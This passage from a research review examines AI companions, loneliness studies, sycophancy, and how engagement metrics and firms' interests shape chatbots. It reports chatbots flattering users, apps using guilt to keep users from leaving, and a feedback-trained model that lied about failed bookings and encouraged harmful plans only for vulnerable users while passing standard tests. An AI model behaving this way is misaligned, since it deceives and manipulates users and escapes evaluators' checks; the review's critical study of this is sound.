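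The claim is still hard to dismiss, because even if only three of the thirty students were right, Replika prevented about three suicide attempts per thousand students surveyed. A loneliness questionnaire probably wouldn't detect this, since the thirty were no more likely to be lonely than the other students.

Many students described more ordinary benefits. Half valued Replika as a friend or companion, and 23.6% described positive changes in how they acted or thought. Apart from the thirty, 23% wrote that Replika had encouraged their relationships with other people, 8% wrote that it had displaced those relationships, and the rest mentioned neither. All participants had used the app for over a month, but 36.7% of them reported no benefit. Maples and colleagues counted benefits from written answers to open questions, so some of these students may have benefited without mentioning it.

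### Chatbots built for therapy

Randomised trials of therapy chatbots provide firmer evidence. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, researchers assigned 210 adults to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list. The participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved more with Therabot for all three problems, and people used it for about six hours on average. An older trial of Woebot, another therapy chatbot, found a 0.44 SD reduction in symptoms of depression after two weeks, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

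The effects in the Therabot trial are several times larger than those in the studies of loneliness. Part of the reason may be that people with symptoms have more room to improve. The trial also compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to beat because people on it know they are not yet getting help. And the researchers monitored Therabot's conversations for signs of danger, which nobody does for a typical user of a companion app.

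The results therefore show that a chatbot can help people when clinicians design it for a specific problem and supervise its use, but not that Replika or ChatGPT has the same effect. The review also cites a test of 29 commercially available chatbots in which none responded adequately to a suicidal crisis.

### Different kinds of heavy user

If only some people benefit, it would help to know who they are. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) studied 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes, three-quarters of them mainly with general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. It used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people whose answers follow similar patterns, to sort them by how useful and enriching they found the AI, how in tune and how close they felt to it, and how far they believed it could have feelings.

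| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness (1–7) | Sense of connection (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |

In one survey, the people who felt closest to their chatbot were the least lonely. But there were only about 30 of them, and the five profiles together explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness. A single survey also can't show whether the chatbot made anyone less lonely.

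The profiles explained much more of the variation in people's sense of connection (34%). Sahandi and Banks take the contrast to mean that AI can meet immediate needs for closeness without resolving a wider lack of human contact. That may be right, but the researchers measured connection by asking people how talking to the AI affected their feelings of closeness and care. They had already grouped people partly by how close they felt to the AI, so a strong link was almost inevitable.

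Participants spent an average of 5.5 hours a week with their chatbot. Once the researchers accounted for participants' profiles, time spent was not significantly related to either outcome. Ten more hours a week was associated with about 0.2 points more loneliness, which could be due to chance. In the Character.AI surveys, people's reasons for using the app also seemed to matter, as well as how intensively they used it.

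Other researchers have drawn the groups differently. Liu and colleagues found seven groups of companion users, including "fulfilled dependent" and "socially challenged frequent" users. Both labels suggest heavy use, but with very different consequences. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 companion users and concluded that age and attachment style (how a person usually relates to people close to them) shape how intimate they become with an AI. So far, these groupings are most useful for deciding which users experiments should study separately. Firms can't yet use them to tell which of their heavy users are doing well.

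### What did the protests over GPT-4o show?

On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI later announced it would stop offering GPT-4o to outside developers in February 2026.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of the posts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, including 6% that did both. One user called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and said losing it suddenly was a huge blow. Others objected mainly to having no choice. One compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches a child's plate away and says, "No, you don't know what you want."

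The posts came from 381 accounts, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. They show that some people were strongly attached to the model, but not how many. People also write public posts to persuade, and a protest gives them a reason to emphasize their distress.

If users' distress at losing GPT-4o was sincere, it would count as emotional dependence on the model. But people also depend on their glasses and would be upset to lose them, because glasses are so useful. Distress can therefore be a sign of both value and dependence, so the important question is whether the dependence harms the person.

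Users' distress at losing a chatbot doesn't show whether it benefited them, because the distress reflects the difference between having the chatbot and what they have left without it. For example, a woman who uses a story app would be more upset to lose it after her friends had drifted away, even if her use of the app had caused this.

Studies of Replika also find that value and dependence go together. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, surveyed 101 users recruited from Reddit forums about the app. On average, these users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. In February 2023, after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children, the company removed erotic role-play from the app. Users' posts then showed signs of mourning and worse mental health. In March, the company offered existing users their old companions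 back. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes another survey, of 123 Replika users, in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

### Thirty disrupted companions

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases in which a company withdrew, restricted or altered a chatbot that people used for companionship. To look for a wider pattern, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of these cases. They also tracked three unrelated forums, including one about films, to allow for background trends.

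For a typical disruption, the odds that a post or comment expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress by 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 12%, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, that 12% rise would bring the share to about 2.2%. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the change, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version.

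These figures describe posts, and the mix of people posting may have changed. Someone who hadn't posted for months might return to complain, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if no individual became more distressed. The researchers also required evidence of a negative reaction before including most events, so updates that nobody minded are missing.

The software used to detect suicidal language adds another source of error. It relies on short sequences of words and was right about 90% of the time in earlier tests. At that accuracy, if 20 of every 1,000 posts were truly suicidal, it would correctly flag 18 of them and wrongly flag 98 others. The wrongly flagged posts could easily include some that mourn the "death" of a chatbot.

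Following users for months after they lose a chatbot would give better evidence on value and dependence. Those who had really benefited should remain worse off unless they found a replacement. If the chatbot had displaced other people, users might be miserable at first and then recover as they resumed old contacts. Do and colleagues followed the forums for only 14 days and found signs that stress eased in that time. This could be because users recovered, switched to another chatbot, or left the forums while still upset.

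Participants in the deactivation experiment had a lasting drop in loneliness, but they had agreed to stop using ChatGPT and had mostly used it for work. Losing an AI companion without warning could have a very different effect.

### What wellbeing studies can miss

Distress is a doubtful measure, but questionnaires have problems too. Most of the randomised studies lasted four weeks or less, which is too short to see a shy person gain the confidence to make a friend. Paying participants also skews who takes part, as the $40 offer in the deactivation experiment did.

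Many studies are too small to detect the effects they test for. A simple comparison needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD. Adjusting for starting scores can roughly halve that number, but the Replika and student trials had far fewer people than even that. Testing many outcomes also increases the risk of false positives. If a chatbot had no effect on ten unrelated outcomes, a study that tested all ten at the usual threshold would still have a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result.

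Averages can also hide opposite effects. If a chatbot makes half of its users less lonely by 0.3 SD and the other half lonelier by the same amount, the average doesn't change. If the gains and losses were unrelated to people's starting scores, the spread of scores would grow by only about 4%, and a trial would need more than 4,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting that increase.

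Self-reports are even weaker evidence when people describe an experience they haven't had. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes two experiments by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria. Students who read about an emotionally intelligent chatbot gave answers suggesting higher psychological but lower social wellbeing than students who read about a more robotic one. But as Petrova notes, the scenarios were imagined, so the answers show how students expected such a chatbot to affect them.

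The evidence for addiction has similar weaknesses. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviewed 51 peer-reviewed papers on attachment to, reliance on and dependence on conversational AI. Of the 22 that studied these relationships directly, 16 provided weak evidence about cause and effect, six provided moderate evidence, and none established a cause. Yan argues that frequent use, or even attachment, should not count as dependence unless people have lost control of their use or it is harming their lives.

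Yan worked alone, excluded preprints and finished collecting papers in early 2026, before the deactivation experiment began. The verdict therefore applies more to the older literature than to the latest experiments. But *People are not becoming “AIholic”* reaches a similar conclusion about ChatGPT. Researchers have developed at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for drug and alcohol problems, without strong evidence that heavy users have lost control or cannot function normally.

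*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who would struggle to meet a deadline without ChatGPT could score highly without being emotionally attached to it. But the lack of good evidence for addiction doesn't show that heavy use is good for people, since someone can waste two hours a night without being addicted.

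### Signs that separate helpful from unhelpful use

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) proposes measuring three things separately: how attached someone is, how easily they can pause or adjust their use, and how well they are sleeping, working and getting on with other people. These measures would distinguish a person who grieves for a lost AI companion but carries on with their life from one who repeatedly loses sleep because they can't stop using it. The paper is an editorial, and nobody has yet tested whether its proposal predicts who will run into trouble. Still, it suggests what to look for, as do the experiments on self-control and displacement.

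| What to check | Suggests benefit | Suggests a problem | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | She uses it about as much as she planned and is glad the next day | She often stays much longer than planned and regrets it | Ask for a plan in advance, then compare it with her use |
| Result | The letter gets sent, or the worry eases | She returns with the same problem, no closer to solving it | Ask again several days later |
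| Human contact | She sees and calls people as much as before, or more | She cancels plans or stops confiding in friends | Ask about specific contacts every few months |
| Flexibility | She can take a break when something else matters more | She tries to cut down and repeatedly fails | Offer a voluntary break and see what happens |

A firm could find some evidence of whether heavy use is beneficial in its own records, such as whether people exceed limits they have set for themselves. But it can't see whether a user still calls her brother unless she mentions it.

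Changes in whom people want to confide in might be an early sign of whether heavy use is beneficial. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the MIT and OpenAI trial. Participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. After a month of assigned personal conversations, preference for humans had fallen by 10.3% and preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. Neither preference changed much among people assigned impersonal topics.

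The assigned topics had no significant effect on how much participants socialised. Participants may have learned that ChatGPT was better than they expected at discussing personal problems, while still seeing their friends as usual. The change would be more worrying if a later survey found that they had stopped confiding in anyone else.

None of these signs is enough alone. A man who relies on ChatGPT to write because of a disability can't easily take a week off from it, but his reliance is practical and may let him keep his job. For a widow with no one to call, time with a chatbot should be compared with the company she could realistically have. Users' own endorsement can mislead too, because a flattering chatbot may persuade someone that her evenings with it are well spent.

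The hardest case is a user who is happy spending long evenings with a chatbot but has gradually started seeing her friends less. She may have made a reasonable choice, or she may not have noticed the change. If she learns that she sees them half as often as last year and still wants to spend her evenings this way, her heavy use is much better evidence that the chatbot benefits her.

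## What happens when approval and return rates shape a model?

A model tends to become more flattering when a firm trains it on users' approval, or releases whichever version brings the most people back. Users like agreement, and they usually rate an answer before they know how the advice will turn out. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that users had liked in testing, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering.

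Experiments confirm that many people prefer sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. There is some evidence, though weaker, that these answers do harm.

### Training and testing

User behaviour can affect a model during training through the reward signal, a score given to each of the model's answers. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT is trained by having the model write answers to a prompt, scoring them, and updating the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

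The weight of each signal matters. Suppose a man asks for an opinion on his bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval makes up 30% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and the model learns to flatter.

User behaviour can also determine which version of a model a firm releases. Engineers build several candidates, compare them in an A/B test and release the one that does best. This can make a model more flattering even if nobody uses ratings to train it.

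Suppose a firm tests five candidates for each update. The candidates differ in flattery by chance, and flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with return rate. If the firm releases the candidate with the highest return rate, it will on average be about 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than the typical candidate. If engineers start each update from the previous winner, five updates will add about 1.7 standard deviations. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, so a small bias in each test could have built up over that time.

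A firm that stopped training on user ratings could still end up with a flattering model if it kept choosing which versions to release by how often users return.

### How OpenAI released a flattering model

OpenAI published two posts about the April 2025 update. The other main source is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

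Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. This was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure.

According to OpenAI, the update combined greater use of feedback, fresher data and changes to memory. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

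Engineers narrowed many candidates down to a handful for A/B testing. Employees called the most successful one HH.

| When (2025) | What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Test users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily | Four unnamed employees |
| Before launch | Expert testers thought the model felt slightly off | OpenAI and an unnamed member of its Model Behavior team |
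| Before launch | Staff discussed HH's sycophancy in a Slack channel | Three unnamed employees |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI released the update, citing positive signals from users who had tried it | OpenAI |
| 27 April | OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery | OpenAI |
| 28 April | OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day | OpenAI |

The accounts differ on how much the company knew. OpenAI said in its post that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The employees' account of the Slack channel suggests that people at the company had already identified the problem. Both could be true if the Slack discussion was never included in the formal test results.

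The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated only from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman had said made ChatGPT too "sycophant-y and annoying". They report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most flattering version but probably not all of the added flattery.

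### Why did the tests miss it?

OpenAI rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, then counted thumbs-up ratings in the A/B test among the signs that the update was good. The test was therefore not an independent check on the training, because a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both.

Before release, OpenAI also tested the model's safety and its ability in subjects such as maths and coding, but it ran no test that specifically measured sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

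*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That is a plausible account of the training. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI, for instance, warmer chatbots lost much of their ratings advantage over time. But OpenAI's account doesn't explain why people complained about HH straight away, before the novelty could have worn off.

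A simpler explanation is that the people who complained were not typical users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and flattery that is pleasant in a private chat can look absurd when posted online. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's posts give no return rates for the days after launch, so most users may have continued to like HH. If so, a longer A/B test with the same measures would probably have favoured it too.

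### Do people prefer advice that flatters them?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. After eight rounds of chat, people with the sycophantic version were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

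Participants rated the sycophantic version's answers about 9% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher. A firm comparing the versions on these measures would have released the sycophantic one.

Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged their side to be in the wrong. Each person read one AI answer and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis of such messages, 75% of people who received a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received a flattering one. Whether the answer's tone was warmer or more machine-like made no significant difference to how right people thought they were, so making a chatbot sound less friendly probably wouldn't solve the problem.

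These experiments had no neutral version for comparison, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people feel guilty rather than from flattery making them stubborn. Firms also rarely choose between a model that always agrees and one that always disapproves. People's preference for flattery is probably weaker when the alternative is a balanced answer.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate in one of the comparisons is zero, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

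That comparison used 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. But according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the models could only answer that the poster was or wasn't at fault, so random guessing would have produced about 50%. To separate flattery from poor judgement, we would also need to know how often the models sided with posters whom users had judged to be in the right.

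Another test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, and the models endorsed 47% of those on which they took a clear side. The typical model took a side on only about 1,430 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set. That is a lot for statements about things like deception and self-harm.

### Three weeks of agreeable advice

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants assigned a chatbot discussed personal decisions with it 12 times over three weeks. For the neutral version, GPT-4o wrote an answer and a second step removed any validation.

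People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better straight afterwards. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral version, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 SD). The two groups did not differ in general mood or in time spent with others. The lower satisfaction would therefore have been missed by a study that measured only mood, or by a firm that looked only at ratings, which favoured the sycophantic version.

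People with the sycophantic version also became more willing to ask it for personal advice, and by the end they were nearly as willing to ask it as close friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may have become less satisfied with human company because the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as their friends did. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not separately vary how understood people felt.

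The difference in social satisfaction also comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs replication. The researchers measured it in weekly surveys, which the group without AI did not take. The trial therefore can't show whether, compared with having no chatbot, sycophantic advice lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it. The conversations also focused on questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, where agreement was most likely to do harm. The finding that people expect to work harder to make themselves understood by a friend or relative comes from a separate experiment, which measured the expectations of 592 people after a single conversation.

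The same team let another 500 people try all three versions without labels. Of these, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly saying that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. If a firm picked its default by majority vote, everyone would get the sycophantic version, including the 45% who preferred something else.

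### A model that misleads only some users

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested what happens when user approval drives training directly, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, as the chatbot and had other language models play the users. In each round, the chatbot answered these simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards answers that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down. The next round used the updated chatbot.

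In one scenario, users wanted to book a ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool returned an error the users couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot told them the booking had gone through or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another scenario, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.

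Harmful behaviour appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded it. The chatbot encouraged harmful plans when it detected clues that a user was gullible or dependent on it, and gave everyone else sound advice.

A firm would find this hard to notice. A safety team that read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable 2% of users. Testers who behaved like independent, sceptical users might never trigger the harmful answers. Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to detect the change. Mixing safety examples into the training improved test scores but did not reduce the harmful behaviour much.

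The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers wrote clues to vulnerability into users' descriptions, and vulnerability may be harder to detect in real people. OpenAI also combined ratings with other signals, which should make such extreme behaviour less likely.

### Training a companion to keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion chatbot app, set out to increase engagement. The company built a reward model, a smaller model that predicts how users will respond to a reply. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. The team did not use the reward model to retrain the chatbot.

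The reward model learned from records of earlier conversations. One version counted a reply as good if the user continued the conversation, and another if the user didn't press the button for a replacement. The company compared the chatbot using each version, and one that combined them, with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What counted as a good reply | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
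|---|---|---|
| The user continued the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user did not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, the combined version would have raised this to about 13%.

The version that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Avoiding replies that users disliked apparently did more to bring them back than choosing replies that kept them talking. The original chatbot was weak by today's standards, so many users probably got a better product.

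Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were less lonely or otherwise better off. They assumed that people stay longer and return more often when they find replies captivating. The paper is unfinished in places, with "X%" where some figures should be, but it does give margins of error for the retention results.

### When users try to say goodbye

Some replies keep people talking without increasing their enjoyment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps responded to a farewell. GPT-4o played the users in this part of the research, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". After four exchanges, the researchers sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app.

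Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional tactic to delay the user. The figure was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, used no such tactics.

Chai had published its efforts to increase retention, yet it had the lowest rate of clingy replies among the five apps. It may have changed its system since 2023, or the clingy replies on the other apps may come from fictional characters with possessive personalities. The test can't show whether a firm trained its chatbot to behave this way or failed to prevent it.

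To test these tactics, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement appears to refer to messages, since the time people stayed rose only about sixfold.

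When people tried to leave, one kind of manipulative reply kept them talking, and curiosity explained much of its effect. Needier or more forceful replies kept some people talking out of anger. Enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and usage data would have counted those messages as engagement.

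Users may be more likely to quit over some of these tactics than others. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after a plea not to leave and 74 after the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm. It was 43 after the chatbot hinted at one more thing, which was not significantly different from the neutral reply. If people behave as they predicted, a firm that tests for retention might drop the cruder tactics and keep the hint, which delayed people most.

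### How Claude's users rated harmful conversations

Ratings from real users follow a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used automated classifiers to look for conversations with Claude that might undermine a user's judgement, for example by giving her false beliefs, replacing her moral judgement or leading her to act against her own values. Severe cases were rare, with even the most common type appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample.

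The team also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of undermining judgement received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types of risk.

Conversations received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. For example, some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still received more thumbs-up ratings than average, presumably because the users didn't know the belief was false.

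A thumbs-down can therefore record harm only if the user notices it before she rates the conversation. If she sends the message that evening and regrets it a week later, her rating will probably still be a thumbs-up.

The comparison doesn't show that people would have rated a more careful answer lower, because they saw only one answer at each point. People who use the rating buttons may also differ from those who don't. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across different subjects, so it isn't just a result of people rating conversations about, say, relationships more highly.

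They also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would choose and can supply the reward signal in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes scored answers higher when they carried more risk to users' judgement. Replacing users' clicks with a model of human preferences may therefore not solve the problem.

The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. Sharma and colleagues note that the mix of people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

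### Did the fixes work?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but did not explain how it would measure it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after OpenAI's study with MIT, safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to three employees, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI introduced break reminders only months later, after reports of severe harm to some users. The doubts were reasonable, since the study did not show that long sessions cause harm, but a reminder that users can ignore doesn't need especially strong evidence.

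In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and more likely to challenge delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The MIT lab also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 still responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

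These results suggest that OpenAI made ChatGPT safer for people in crisis, but they don't show whether it stopped flattering ordinary users about their business plans or arguments with relatives. Cheng and colleagues included GPT-5 among their 11 models, but the averages they emphasise can't show whether it did better than the others. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* offers weak evidence either way, reporting that some users still find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, while the writer's own five tests suggested otherwise.

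OpenAI also analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release. It estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time. Without a comparable figure for GPT-4o, the estimate doesn't show whether GPT-5 reduced attachment.

Some users disliked GPT-5's colder manner, and OpenAI later let people choose a friendlier personality. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

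This doesn't show that OpenAI intended to make ChatGPT more flattering again, since a more accurate or faster assistant could also attract more daily users. But HH had also brought people back more often, so a team trying to meet the target would need a separate test for sycophancy to tell whether it had made the assistant better or just more flattering.

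## How do conflicts of interest shape what firms publish?

The firms that gain from greater chatbot use also hold the best records of it and choose how much to publish. There is no clear public evidence that a chatbot firm has hidden a finished study of its users' wellbeing. But the usage percentages that firms publish tend to make emotional use look rare, and outsiders seldom get the data needed to check these figures. Research on drugs and social media also suggests that a sponsor's interests can affect the evidence even without misconduct.

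### Who holds which data?

A firm that runs a chatbot has records of every message, when each user returned and which version of the model they used, along with the results of its A/B tests. It can also survey users and match their answers to their logs, as OpenAI did for its work with MIT.

Outside researchers have to pay users for data or ask them to share it, and they get much less than the firms have. Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI and later asked them to share their ChatGPT usage records, which about half of them did. Only about a fifth of the Character.AI users in the Stanford survey donated chat logs. People who share their conversations probably have less in them to be embarrassed about, so the most intense relationships may be missing. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by running their own chatbot, but so they weren't studying a commercial product.

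Firms also have more people to analyse the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), by Joseph Bak-Coleman and others, points out that technology companies employ large teams of researchers who have no obligation to share what they find. Their budgets far exceed those of the best-funded university labs.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations, which can be very intimate, but a weaker reason to withhold averages. In its study of nearly 40 million interactions, OpenAI kept only its classifiers' labels and none of the text. A firm could use the same method to publish, for example, how emotional use differs between users with month-old accounts and users with two-year-old accounts.

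### What has each firm published?

| Firm | Published | Apparently not published by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Log study and trial with MIT (March 2025); posts on the flattering update (April–May 2025); topics of ChatGPT messages (September 2025); rates of distress and attachment (October 2025) | A/B results set against any measure of wellbeing; return rates for the update it withdrew |
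| Anthropic | Share of Claude conversations that are emotional (June 2025); study of conversations that may undermine users' judgement (2026) | A study that follows users' loneliness or wellbeing over time |
| Character.AI | User numbers and average time spent, mostly through interviews | Any wellbeing study of its users |
| Replika | No wellbeing study of its own, although academics have surveyed its users | Retention or time spent, set against wellbeing |
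| Meta | Deactivation study of Facebook and Instagram, with academics (2025) | Any wellbeing study of people who use its chatbots |
| xAI | Sycophancy test scores for some Grok models (2025) | Any wellbeing study of people who use its companion characters |

The firms that sell AI companions have published the least, although their users are the most likely to become attached. OpenAI has published the most, which is partly why so much of the criticism concerns ChatGPT. That criticism gives other firms a reason not to publish.

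### The same behaviour, counted differently

Most published figures on emotional use are percentages, and they vary greatly depending on what the researchers counted. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), written largely by OpenAI staff, sorted a sample of 1.1 million conversations by topic. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) did something similar with about 4.5 million conversations. The table compares their results with those of two groups of outside researchers, Kirk and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues.

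| Unit of counting | Type of use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Claude conversations | Emotional support, personal advice or companionship | 2.9% |
| Conversations from the deactivation experiment | Relationships or personal reflection | 3.2% |
| UK adults, daily | AI for company or emotional support | 4% |
| UK adults, weekly | AI for company or emotional support | 8% |
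| UK adults, in the past year | AI for company or emotional support | 33% |
| People in the deactivation experiment, ever | AI for any social purpose | 80% |

These figures are compatible. The average ChatGPT user sends about 25 messages a week, or 1,300 a year, so 1.9% is about 25 messages a year. If a third of users sent all the personal messages, each would send about 75 a year, or three every fortnight. The deactivation experiment produced both kinds of figure, 3.2% and 80%, from one group of people.

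Anthropic's 2.9% is also a share of conversations. Someone who talks to Claude once a day and brings it a personal problem once every five weeks would match that average almost exactly. Anthropic also reported that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. This is good evidence that people mainly use Claude for tasks, but it doesn't show how many people treat it as a companion.

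The topic labels also matter, because one request can fit several of them. The largest category of ChatGPT use was practical guidance, at 28.8%. A man's request for help wording an apology to his daughter might fall under practical guidance, writing, or relationships.

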